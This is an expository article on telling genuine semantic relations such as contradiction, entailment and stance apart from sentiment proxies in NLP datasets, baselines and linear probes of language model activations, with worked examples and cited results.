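# Distinguishing semantic understanding from sentiment proxies in probes and evaluations

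## What it means to detect a relation rather than sentiment

Software that detects contradictions takes two texts and reports whether both could be true, while sentiment analysis software takes one text and reports whether its tone is positive or negative. Their answers often coincide because people often use negative words to deny a claim, so a system built to find contradictions can score well by measuring tone alone. Researchers face this problem both when they evaluate language models and when they train probes, which are small classifiers that look for a property in a model's internal activity.

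"Every guest danced happily until dawn" and "By midnight the last delighted guest had gone home" cannot both describe the same party, though all their emotional words are positive. Anyone who accepts "The flood destroyed every house in the village" must also accept "The village suffered terrible damage." A system that answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence has a negative tone gets both pairs wrong. It misses the contradiction in the party pair and reports one in the flood pair. A rule that compares the two tones and answers "contradiction" when they differ does slightly better. It finds no contradiction in either pair, which is correct for the flood pair, but only because the tones match and not because of what the sentences say about the flood.

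### The relations

The study of such pairs is called natural language inference, where one text is the premise and the other is the hypothesis. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual three labels: entailment if a reader can infer the hypothesis from the premise, contradiction if a reader can infer the hypothesis's negation, and neutral otherwise. Entailment may not hold in reverse. If every house was destroyed, the damage was terrible, but damage can be terrible while some houses still stand.

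Researchers have to choose how strictly to define a relation such as contradiction. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) discusses a strict definition, under which two sentences are contradictory if no possible world makes both true, but adopts a looser one, under which they are contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory only under the looser definition, since each could have sold the other a boat.

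To label the relation between two texts, someone has to decide whether they describe the same event. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean", which contradicts the same sentence about the Atlantic if there was one boat and is neutral towards it if there were two. But if annotators always assume a single event, even unrelated sentences, such as one about a Supreme Court appointment and one about somebody's lunch, count as contradictions. The researchers therefore tied each pair to one photograph. Workers saw a caption such as "Two dogs are running through a field" and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs. When further annotators checked about a tenth of them, all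 five judgments matched on only 58%, although at least three matched on 98%. A difference of a point or two in accuracy on such data may therefore be due to noise in the labels.

None of these definitions mentions tone or the word "not". De Marneffe and colleagues sorted the contradictions in one entailment benchmark by what produced them. Antonyms accounted for 15.0%, negation for 8.8% and world knowledge for 27.5%. In one world-knowledge case, both sentences are neutral in tone, but the text dates the founding of Microsoft's Israeli branch to 1989 and the hypothesis gives that date for Microsoft itself. In a second collection, 131 contradictions from news, Wikipedia and similar sources, negation accounted for 17.6% and mismatched numbers for 29.0%.

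Support and opposition are relations between a text and a claim or other target, usually called stance. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) framed the task as deciding whether the author is in favour of the target, the author is against it, or neither inference is likely. *Stance Detection* (Burnham, 2023) defines stance more briefly as how a person would answer a proposition. The label therefore depends on the wording of the target. In an example from Mohammad and colleagues, a tweet defending the rights of pregnant women counts as "favour" if the target is the legalization of abortion and as "against" if the target is the pro-life movement.

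Truth is a relation between a single statement and the world. "The Titanic sank on its first voyage" is true although it is grim, and "The Titanic reached New York safely" is false although it is cheerful. Entailment does not guarantee that a hypothesis is true, since a false premise entails many false hypotheses.

### Sentiment, charged words, negation and stance

Sentiment, often called valence in work on model internals, is the positive or negative emotional tone of a text. Lexical polarity is the positive or negative tone of a single word, regardless of context. *Recognizing Contextual Polarity* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2009) calls this prior polarity, the value a word would have in a sentiment dictionary, and shows how much it can differ from the polarity of the phrase in context. For example, "Gavin Elementary School was condemned in April 2004" contains the strongly negative word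 "condemned" but expresses no opinion. The paper's annotators marked as positive a remark that some enemy "have not succeeded, and will never succeed" in breaking the will of a valiant people.

Negation turns a true statement into a false one and a false statement into a true one. Mohammad (2020) notes in *Sentiment Analysis* that negation words change the sentiment of a sentence without having strong sentiment themselves. A classifier trained on lopsided data may still treat "not" as another negative word, in which case negation words should be grouped with lexical polarity cues for that classifier.

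Stance can conflict with all of these. Burnham's example is "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", a happy sentence from an opponent. Mohammad's is "Romney will be a terrible president", which in 2012 probably came from an Obama supporter. Researchers have not always kept the terms separate. Wilson and colleagues counted stance as a kind of sentiment, so "She's against the bill" expressed negative sentiment by definition. Ten years later, Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, were still correcting the assumption that negative tone means "against" and positive tone means "in favour".

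The table sets out five invented remarks on a plan to close a coal plant.

| Remark | Charged words | Negation | Sentiment | Stance on closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closing it is a wonderful gift to our children." | positive | no | positive | support |
| "That plant has poisoned this town for years." | negative | no | negative | support |
| "We will never regret closing it." | negative | yes | positive | support |
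| "The plant is a treasure and I love it." | positive | no | positive | opposition |
| "Keep the plant open." | none | no | neutral | opposition |

A system that tracks charged words, negation, or overall tone will get the stance right on some rows and wrong on others, so its score depends on which rows are more common in the dataset.

### Activations, probes, directions and AUROC

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a list of numbers attached to it, its activations. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists form a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

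h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms it at each token. Nothing in this sum comes with a label saying "contradiction" or "cheerful". To look for such a property, a researcher collects activations for texts whose labels are known and fits a classifier to them.

The simplest such classifier is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it computes a score

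s = w · h + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A score above zero means "yes". The researcher fits w and b on some examples and tests them on others. The language model itself does not change.

The weights also define a direction, a line through the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that line an activation lies. An even simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations of the positive examples and subtract the average of the negative ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the positive and negative averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) would fall on the positive side because 2.5 is above the midpoint of 2, and its second number would not affect the result.

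Sentiment has a linear direction in a language model's activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to look for it in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the probe's direction and the difference between the average positive and negative activations had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means the same direction. One version, fitted on 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives, still gave readable results on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The direction also reflects context as well as the polarity of individual words. In a sentence like "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" is negative at first and becomes positive some layers later. With that same version of the direction, 96% of 27 negated examples flipped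 in this way. A linear probe can therefore pick up sentiment easily. If a researcher trains a probe to find contradictions, and contradictions in the training data tend to sound negative, the probe may learn the sentiment direction instead.

Researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a probe's scores without choosing a cut-off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) notes that the AUROC does not shift when one class is rarer than the other, which makes it convenient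 for comparing datasets. However, a probe can still achieve a high AUROC by detecting a proxy, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the relation itself.

### How tone alone scores 80%

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 sentence pairs. In half of them the first sentence contradicts the second, and in the other half it entails the second. The second sentence sounds negative in 400 of the contradictions and 100 of the entailments.

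| | Second sentence negative | Second sentence not negative |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 400 | 100 |
| Agreement | 100 | 400 |

The rule "negative means contradiction" gets 400 contradictions and 400 agreements right, for an accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It is right on all 800 pairs where tone matches the label and wrong on all 200 of the others, the conflict items.

The rule's overall AUROC is 0.80, which would not look alarming. The rule produces only two scores, high and low. A random contradiction scores high and a random agreement scores low with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, which adds 0.16. On the conflict items alone, the AUROC is 0.

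If a is a system's accuracy on the aligned pairs and c its accuracy on the conflict items, its overall accuracy here is 0.8a + 0.2c, so different systems can have the same score. A system that compares meanings but errs on a fifth of all pairs, whatever their tone, scores 80%. So does a system that mostly follows tone, with 95% on the aligned pairs and 20% on the conflict items. A system can even score 90% overall by getting every aligned pair right and only half of the conflict items. An overall score guarantees that the system gets most of the conflict items right only if it is above 90%. That threshold depends on the 80/20 split, and in real data the split is unknown until someone counts it. Researchers therefore report the four cells of the table separately.

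A skew like this can come from annotation artifacts, which are patterns introduced when a dataset is written or labelled, and it may not carry over to other data. If the second sentence were negative in half of the contradictions and half of the agreements, the same rule would drop to 50% accuracy.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that a model "detects contradiction" may mean that sentiment does not predict the labels in the test data, that the model's activations encode the relation, or that the model uses the relation to produce its answer.

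The claim about labels concerns the dataset, so a researcher can check it without examining the model's internals. The claim is false in the invented example, so the 80% figure cannot be used to distinguish a model that relies on tone from one that does not. This doesn't show that any particular model relies on tone. Clean labels would not show what a given model has learned either.

The usual evidence for the claim about activations is a probe, and the strength of that evidence depends on the test data. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if the probe works on fresh examples from the same source as its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone has altered the inputs that the property depends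 on. A contradiction probe that scores 80% on held-out pairs from the table above shows only weak decodability, and a sentiment direction would show it equally well. To learn whether the probe follows the relation or the tone, the researcher has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

Even a probe that passes does not show that the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the things probing can establish and "the model uses P" among those it cannot, because activations may hold information that no later layer uses. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports such a case, in one model and on a corpus built from 28 conversations. A probe detected the expertise of the model's conversation partner most easily at layer 8, but changing the activations affected the output only near layer 36. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports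 the reverse in vision models that count objects. Swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

Whether a model's answers depend on a sentiment direction is a separate question from whether a probe can find sentiment without that direction. Tigges and colleagues tested the first by removing the sentiment direction from a model's activations, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) tested the second by removing a valence direction from a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and training a new probe on what remained. The AUROC for sentiment fell only from 0.909 to 0.907. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments measured different things and used different models and directions.

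## Checking whether labels can be guessed from words or half the input

Before testing any model, a researcher can check whether a dataset's labels can be guessed from tone or wording. This requires only the data, a sentiment scorer and a simple classifier. The researcher first counts how often each label occurs with each sentiment, then checks whether single words predict the label, and finally trains the classifier on only part of each example.

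### Counting labels against sentiment

The researcher scores every text with a sentiment tool and tabulates the scores against the labels, as in the table of 1,000 invented pairs above. If sentiment and label are unrelated, negative texts make up about the same share of every label.

Such a count would have revealed a problem early in the Story Cloze Test. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, asked systems to choose between two endings to a four-sentence story. They likened the right ending to an entailed hypothesis and the wrong one to a contradicting hypothesis, and they expected any model that did well to have some deeper understanding of stories. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, built a classifier that used only the style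 of the endings. It picked the right one 72.4% of the time without reading the story, compared with 50% for guessing. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that other teams reached high accuracy with sentence length, sentiment and negation.

*Incorporating Structured Commonsense Knowledge in Story Completion* (2018) deliberately used sentiment to choose story endings. It scored each sentence with VADER, a tool that combines a dictionary of emotionally charged words with a few rules, then trained a network to predict the tone of the ending from the tone of the first four sentences. Cheerful stories often end cheerfully, so this is a sensible way to choose endings, but it also means that a good score on the test is poor evidence that a system has followed the plot.

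Sentiment tools also make mistakes, such as scoring the neutral report about the condemned school as negative. Random errors like this make the labels look more alike in sentiment than they are, so an even table from a crude tool is only weak evidence that they don't differ.

### Finding give-away words

Poliak and colleagues looked for words that reveal the label by computing the share of a word's occurrences that fall under each label:

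p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the logarithm of the ratio of p(label | word) to the label's overall frequency, so a PMI of zero means the word carries no information about that label. With three equally common labels, if 60% of the examples containing a word are contradictions, the word's PMI with the contradiction label is log(0.6/0.333), or about 0.59.

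Both measures can be misleading for rare words. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, gets a perfect score that may be due to chance. Poliak and colleagues left out words with fewer than five occurrences and ranked the highest-scoring words by frequency. Gururangan and colleagues instead added 100 to every count. The rare word's counts under the three labels become 105, 100 and 100, and its share of contradictions drops from 100% to 34%. If 2,000 of a word's 3,000 occurrences are in contradictions, its share drops only from 67% to 64%.

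Both teams examined SNLI, the photo-caption pairs that Bowman and colleagues collected. Negation words such as "nobody" and "no" pointed to contradiction, but so did "sleeping" and "cat". Sleeping rules out almost any other activity a photo might show, and many of the photos showed dogs, which workers could contradict by writing "cat". "Sad" pointed to neutral, so gloomy words were the wrong cue for contradiction. Workers probably used "sad" because they needed a caption that might be true, and it adds a detail the photo does not settle.

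*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019) measures how well negation predicts contradiction in SNLI and how often it appears. Of the pairs that contain "no", "not" or "n't", 58.4% are contradictions, against 33.3% by chance. But only 3.3% of contradictions contain one of these words, compared with 1.1% of entailments. These figures imply that about 1.9% of all pairs contain negation, so a classifier that answered "contradiction" on those pairs and guessed on the rest would beat pure guessing by only half a percentage point. A similar rule for antonyms would gain almost two points. When one sentence contains an antonym of a word in the other, the pair is a contradiction 61.2% of the time, and 12.2% of contradictions contain such an antonym.

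A model may still learn a cue that is too rare to raise its score much. Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a network trained on SNLI, on pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is not more cheerful than the woman". The first sentence entails the second, but InferSent tended to label pairs that differed by a "not" as contradictions. It scored 45.2% on them, compared with 84.8% on SNLI's test set.

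### Training a classifier on half the input

Counting single words misses cues that depend on several words together, so the next check is a partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher chooses which part to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the result, and tests it. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot compare it with the premise, so if it does better than always choosing the most common label, it must be using cues in the hypothesis itself.

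Gururangan and colleagues gave only the SNLI hypotheses to fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and adjacent word pairs. It got 67.0% right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it got about 53%. Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six, the network clearly beat always choosing the most common label. The table gives some of their results.

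| Dataset | How its makers got the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | software filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | software replaced words in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
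| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gains are largest where workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of the workers' habits to the instructions for SNLI, where the sample entailment for a caption about two dogs was "There are animals outdoors." Both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of entailment. Length also helped predict the label, since half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

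In other datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier succeeded for different reasons. SPR, for example, includes hypotheses about whether a participant in an event was sentient. The classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which requires knowledge of the world but not the premise. In FN+, replacing words often produced ungrammatical hypotheses. Poliak and colleagues found that, among sampled hypotheses that the classifier labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed. Researchers therefore need to examine the examples a baseline gets right as well as its score.

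The baseline can also divide a test set. Gururangan and colleagues called an item "easy" if their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got it right and "hard" if it got it wrong, then re-tested three of the best models of the time. The strongest scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. These drops suggest that the models relied on the artifacts, though 72.7% on the hard SNLI items is still far above chance.

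Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy items and training on the rest can create new artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a sign that the pair is not a contradiction. They suggest balancing each cue across the labels instead.

### The word "not" in an argument task

In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) built a dataset that seemed to require reasoning. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate assumptions, called warrants, and the system has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The warrant "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" makes the reason support the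 claim, while "All other search engines redirect to Google" makes it support the opposite claim. Their neural models did poorly in early experiments, and the team concluded that a system could not solve the task from the words and phrases alone.

Two years later BERT, an early transformer model, reached 77% in its best run, close to the 79.8% average of people without training. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, doubted that BERT had the background knowledge to do this honestly. They measured how useful each word was as a cue. A cue applies to an item if it appears in exactly one of the two warrants. If it applies to α of the n items, then

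productivity = (applicable items where the warrant with the cue is correct) / α

coverage = α / n

The strongest single-word cue was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items would give an accuracy of 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. On the test set alone, where productivity was 52%, the same strategy would give less than 52%. So "not" cannot explain an accuracy of 77% by itself, but Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are".

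Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, and its best run reached 71%. Adding only the reasons raised the best run to 75%, and adding only the claims raised it to 73%. They added these gains of four and two points to 71% and concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. The sum is rough because each figure is the best of 20 runs, and runs varied widely.

Their stronger evidence came from adding a copy of every test item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each warrant was now right once and wrong once, so the warrants alone could not predict the answer. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50%, and its best run reached only 53%. Habernal and colleagues had added similar items to their training data and found that their models then did no better than guessing. They attributed this to the difficulty of the task, but it could equally have meant that the shortcut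 was gone.

Tone may have been one of the weaker cues. In an earlier paper, *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), Niven and Kao discussed an item with the reason that comments add a lot to an article and are a pleasure to read. In one warrant, comment sections are a "welcome distraction", while in the other they "always distract me". A system could choose correctly by matching the pleasant warrant to the pleasant reason. When Niven and Kao withheld the claim, their system's accuracy fell only from 64.43% to 60.60%. They did not measure how much of the remaining accuracy was due to sentiment.

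### Newer datasets

Researchers now often ask language models to write test data, and the artifacts persist. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4 and two other models from 2023. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI. A simple word-count classifier got 64% on SNLI and 82% on the hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote. A fine-tuned BERT got 72% and 88%. The patterns these classifiers learned from human-written hypotheses thus predicted the labels even better in GPT-4's text. BERT classifiers trained on the machine-written data got 86% to 96%.

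The machine-written hypotheses were very repetitive. GPT-4 produced the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in 133,629 training pairs, usually to contradict a premise about some other activity. A classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the machine-written datasets, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. Proebsting and Poliak still agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. The usual quality control, checking that labels are correct, therefore does not show whether they are easy to guess.

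A dataset that software generates from logical formulas can have the same flaw. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents puzzles in which a system reads a paragraph of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. It draws its sentences at random so that knowledge of the world does not help. GPT-4 scored 33.7%, almost exactly chance, when given the statements without the premises. But a classifier trained on the statements alone scored 63.2%. The classifier could learn the generator's phrasing from a whole training set, while GPT-4 saw only a handful of examples in its prompt. The generator used a stock phrase such as "The claim that … holds true" for well over 90% of true and false statements but only 37.9% of uncertain ones. Training a new model, the third step in Feng and colleagues' procedure, therefore matters because asking an existing model to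 answer without the premises tests for prior knowledge and can miss patterns in the data.

The labels were even easier to guess from word overlap. True and false statements repeat or negate a proposition from the paragraph, while uncertain statements use one from outside the argument. Chen and colleagues wrote a rule that answers "uncertain" if the proposition does not occur in the paragraph and otherwise looks for negating phrases to choose between true and false. It scored 71.8% from the text alone and 79.6% when given the generator's record of which proposition was which. Only three of the ten language models they tested scored above 79.6%.

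They then re-scored the models on the items that the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 fell from 88.8% to 83.2%, while Llama3-70B, an older and weaker model, fell from 64.6% to 49.1%. The gap between them grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points, so the full test had understated it. Llama3-70B's drop could come from comparing words, but it could also come from a habit of answering "uncertain" whenever a proof is hard to find. The model answered "uncertain" on 56% of all items when only 35% were uncertain, and this habit would lower its score here because the rule errs mainly on true and false items.

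Fact verification has a related problem in its evidence. Systems read a claim with some evidence and answer "support", "refute" or "not enough information". In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) studied how datasets create "not enough information" examples. Some datasets replace the evidence with a fixed placeholder, and others use a passage on an unrelated topic. Real cases are harder because the passage is on topic but does not settle the claim.

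Qiu and colleagues trained models on scientific claims with placeholder examples and measured F1 for the label "not enough information". F1 is 1 if a model finds every such case with no false alarms and 0 if it finds none. The models scored 1.000 on new placeholder examples and 0.000 on relevant but inconclusive passages, in all five runs of each of three models. Models trained on unrelated passages did only a little better. They recognized 21.6% of 54 inconclusive examples that people had checked and mistook most of the others for support. They had learned to notice a change of topic, which doesn't help determine whether a passage on the right topic proves the claim.

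Larger models can acquire this fault during training. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose chat model, scored 0.793 on the inconclusive passages before fine-tuning and 0.054 after fine-tuning on placeholders. Fine-tuning on a balanced mixture of all the constructions gave 0.817. Qiu and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a score for this label also say how the examples were made and give a separate score for each method.

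### When the baseline fails

A dataset may contain a simple shortcut even if a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the two words together gave the label but neither did alone. A classifier given both sides could use the code words to score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

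Sentiment can work in just this way. Suppose that half of the premises and half of the hypotheses in a dataset are negative, and that the labels follow the tones:

| | Hypothesis positive | Hypothesis negative |
|---|---|---|
| Premise positive | entailment | contradiction |
| Premise negative | contradiction | entailment |

Half of the negative hypotheses are contradictions and half are entailments, and the same holds for the positive ones. The first count, the word statistics and the hypothesis-only classifier would all show no problem, yet a system that only checks whether the premise and hypothesis have the same tone would get every item right. The sentiment count therefore needs another column for whether the two tones match.

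Feng and colleagues also found a natural case in SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously misclassified. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The most similar training examples showed children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses about crying that workers had labelled as contradictions. The model could infer from "camera" that the scene was happy and from "crying" that the hypothesis did not match that mood, without access to what the premise said about the boy.

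Testing a classifier on half the input can miss cues, as the SICK dataset shows. In the tests by Poliak and colleagues, the hypothesis-only network did no better on SICK than always guessing the most common label. But Lai and Hockenmaier (2014), cited by Gururangan and colleagues, found that negation and the overlap between the two sentences predicted SICK's labels well. A classifier given only one of the sentences cannot measure overlap. Even a classifier given the full input can miss a cue if it is too simple or if the rest of the input obscures the cue. In JustLogic, a word-based classifier given both the paragraph and the statement scored 38.4%, far below the 63.2% for the statement alone.

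### When the baseline succeeds

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a model could predict labels without the premise, but not that a given model does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, ignores the premise. After training on SNLI, RoBERTa scored 70% from half the input and 91% from all of it.

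Two researchers selected SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label, without changing the hypothesis. One original premise described a little girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicted the hypothesis that she was riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong. One researcher made the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers, and the two agreed well.

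The table shows the full RoBERTa's accuracy on the 300 edited SNLI items, with 50 for each change of label. The model had no further training on such items.

| Label before the edit | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is about 73%, well below the 91% on the ordinary test set but far above what a model that ignored the premise could reach. On 300 items from a related task, in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa scored 75% and 76% in the two directions. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a model might be ignoring the context but cannot prove that it is.

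The result is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. RoBERTa almost always stopped predicting "contradiction" when the new premise supported the hypothesis. But when the new premise changed the correct label from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time, so whatever made those hypotheses look neutral often affected its prediction more than the new premise did.

A model can also use the premise without detecting how it relates to the hypothesis. To rule out simple word cues, Srikanth and Rudinger ran a word-based classifier on the full edited items, and it got only 16% of the SNLI ones right. But that classifier adds up a separate contribution from each word or short phrase, so it cannot capture whether a word in the hypothesis has a match in the premise. RoBERTa could have passed many of the edited items by associating "Sahara" with "desert". Ruling this out would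 take edits that change the label but keep the topic and tone the same. This requirement is stricter than that of most contrast sets, which are sets of items with small edits that change the label.

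## Opposition to a claim and negative tone

Researchers have measured the sentiment proxy most directly in stance detection, where some datasets label both the author's position and the tone of the text. With both labels, a researcher can count how often tone predicts the wrong stance and check what a model does in those cases. Partial-input baselines can show only that a model might be using a shortcut.

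### Why supporters can sound negative

Bar-Haim, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2017), in *Stance Classification of Context-Dependent Claims*, broke the stance of a claim on a debate topic into three parts. The topic expresses an attitude towards some target, the claim expresses an attitude towards a target of its own, and the two targets are either on the same side or opposed. If each part is +1 or −1, then

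stance = claim's sentiment × relation between the targets × topic's sentiment

Suppose the topic is "The city should ban cars from the centre", which is negative about cars. A sentence's stance on this topic is the product of three signs: the sentence's tone, whether the thing it describes goes with cars (+1) or competes with them (−1), and the topic's attitude to cars (−1). "Exhaust fumes harm children" gives (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1, or support, and "Driving is a joy" gives (+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1, or opposition. Inferring stance from tone alone would get both wrong. It would get "Bicycles make a street pleasant" right, but only because bicycles compete with cars, which gives (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1.

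### The SemEval 2016 tweets

Mohammad and colleagues labelled 4,163 tweets used in a language-processing competition at SemEval 2016. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance toward one of five targets: atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, or the statement that climate change is a real concern. A few months later, at least five people judged whether each tweet's language was positive or negative. They did not see the target, so they were less likely to let the author's position affect their judgment of its tone.

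The table shows the approximate share of each tone among tweets with each stance.

| Stance | Positive | Negative | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| Against | 30% | 67% | 3% |
| Neither | 33% | 55% | 12% |

The first and last rows come from *Stance Detection on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2021), and the middle row is the dataset's totals minus those two rows. The paper's text attributes the last row's figures to opposing tweets, but the dataset has too few neutral-toned tweets for that to be right.

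Supporters and opponents both wrote mostly negative tweets. Because there were about twice as many opponents as supporters, even a positive tweet was more likely to be against its target (about 46%) than in favour of it (about 28%). The association between stance and sentiment, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

The mismatch varies by target. About 60% of the tweets on atheism were positive in tone, yet 63% opposed atheism. On climate change, half of the tweets were negative, but 59% agreed that it was a real concern. Aldayel and Magdy found a similar pattern in 2019 in a separate collection of 6,324 replies, where 54% of supportive replies were negative.

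Mohammad and colleagues also calculated how well a system could detect stance if it knew the tone of every tweet perfectly. For each target, the system treated positive tweets as either favourable or opposed, whichever worked better. Its score was the average of F1 for "favour" and "against", on a scale from 0 to 100. Over all tweets together, it scored 57.2, while a baseline that always chose each target's most common stance scored 65.2. When they scored each target separately and averaged the results, the system scored 53.1 and the baseline 40.1. Tone therefore carries some information about stance, but not enough to determine it.

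Knowing a tweet's tone was least useful for predicting its stance when the tweet was about someone other than the target. For example, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is against Donald Trump without mentioning him. Predicting stance from perfect knowledge of tone scored 33.3 on tweets like this, compared with 65.3 on tweets that expressed an opinion of the target itself. Tweets about someone else made up about 27% of the opposing tweets but only 5% of the supportive ones.

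Sentiment dictionaries didn't help a trained classifier detect stance either. Mohammad and colleagues added them to a classifier that used short sequences of words and characters. Its score for detecting sentiment rose from 73.3 to 78.9, but its score for detecting stance fell from 69.0 to 66.8.

### Positive and negative words in VAST

Tweets are short and often angry, so the pattern could differ in longer arguments. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) introduced VAST, a dataset built from readers' comments on debates in *The New York Times*. Each of its 23,525 examples pairs a comment with one of 5,634 topics and labels the comment's stance on that topic as "pro", "con" or "neutral". The annotators found few neutral comments, so the researchers made over 90% of the neutral examples by pairing comments with unrelated topics.

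They then counted the positive and negative words in the test comments using a sentiment dictionary. Of the "pro" comments, 80% had more positive than negative words, but only 41% of the "con" comments had more negative than positive words. A rule that guessed the stance from whichever kind of word was more common would have an average accuracy of about 60% over the two labels, compared with 50% for random guessing.

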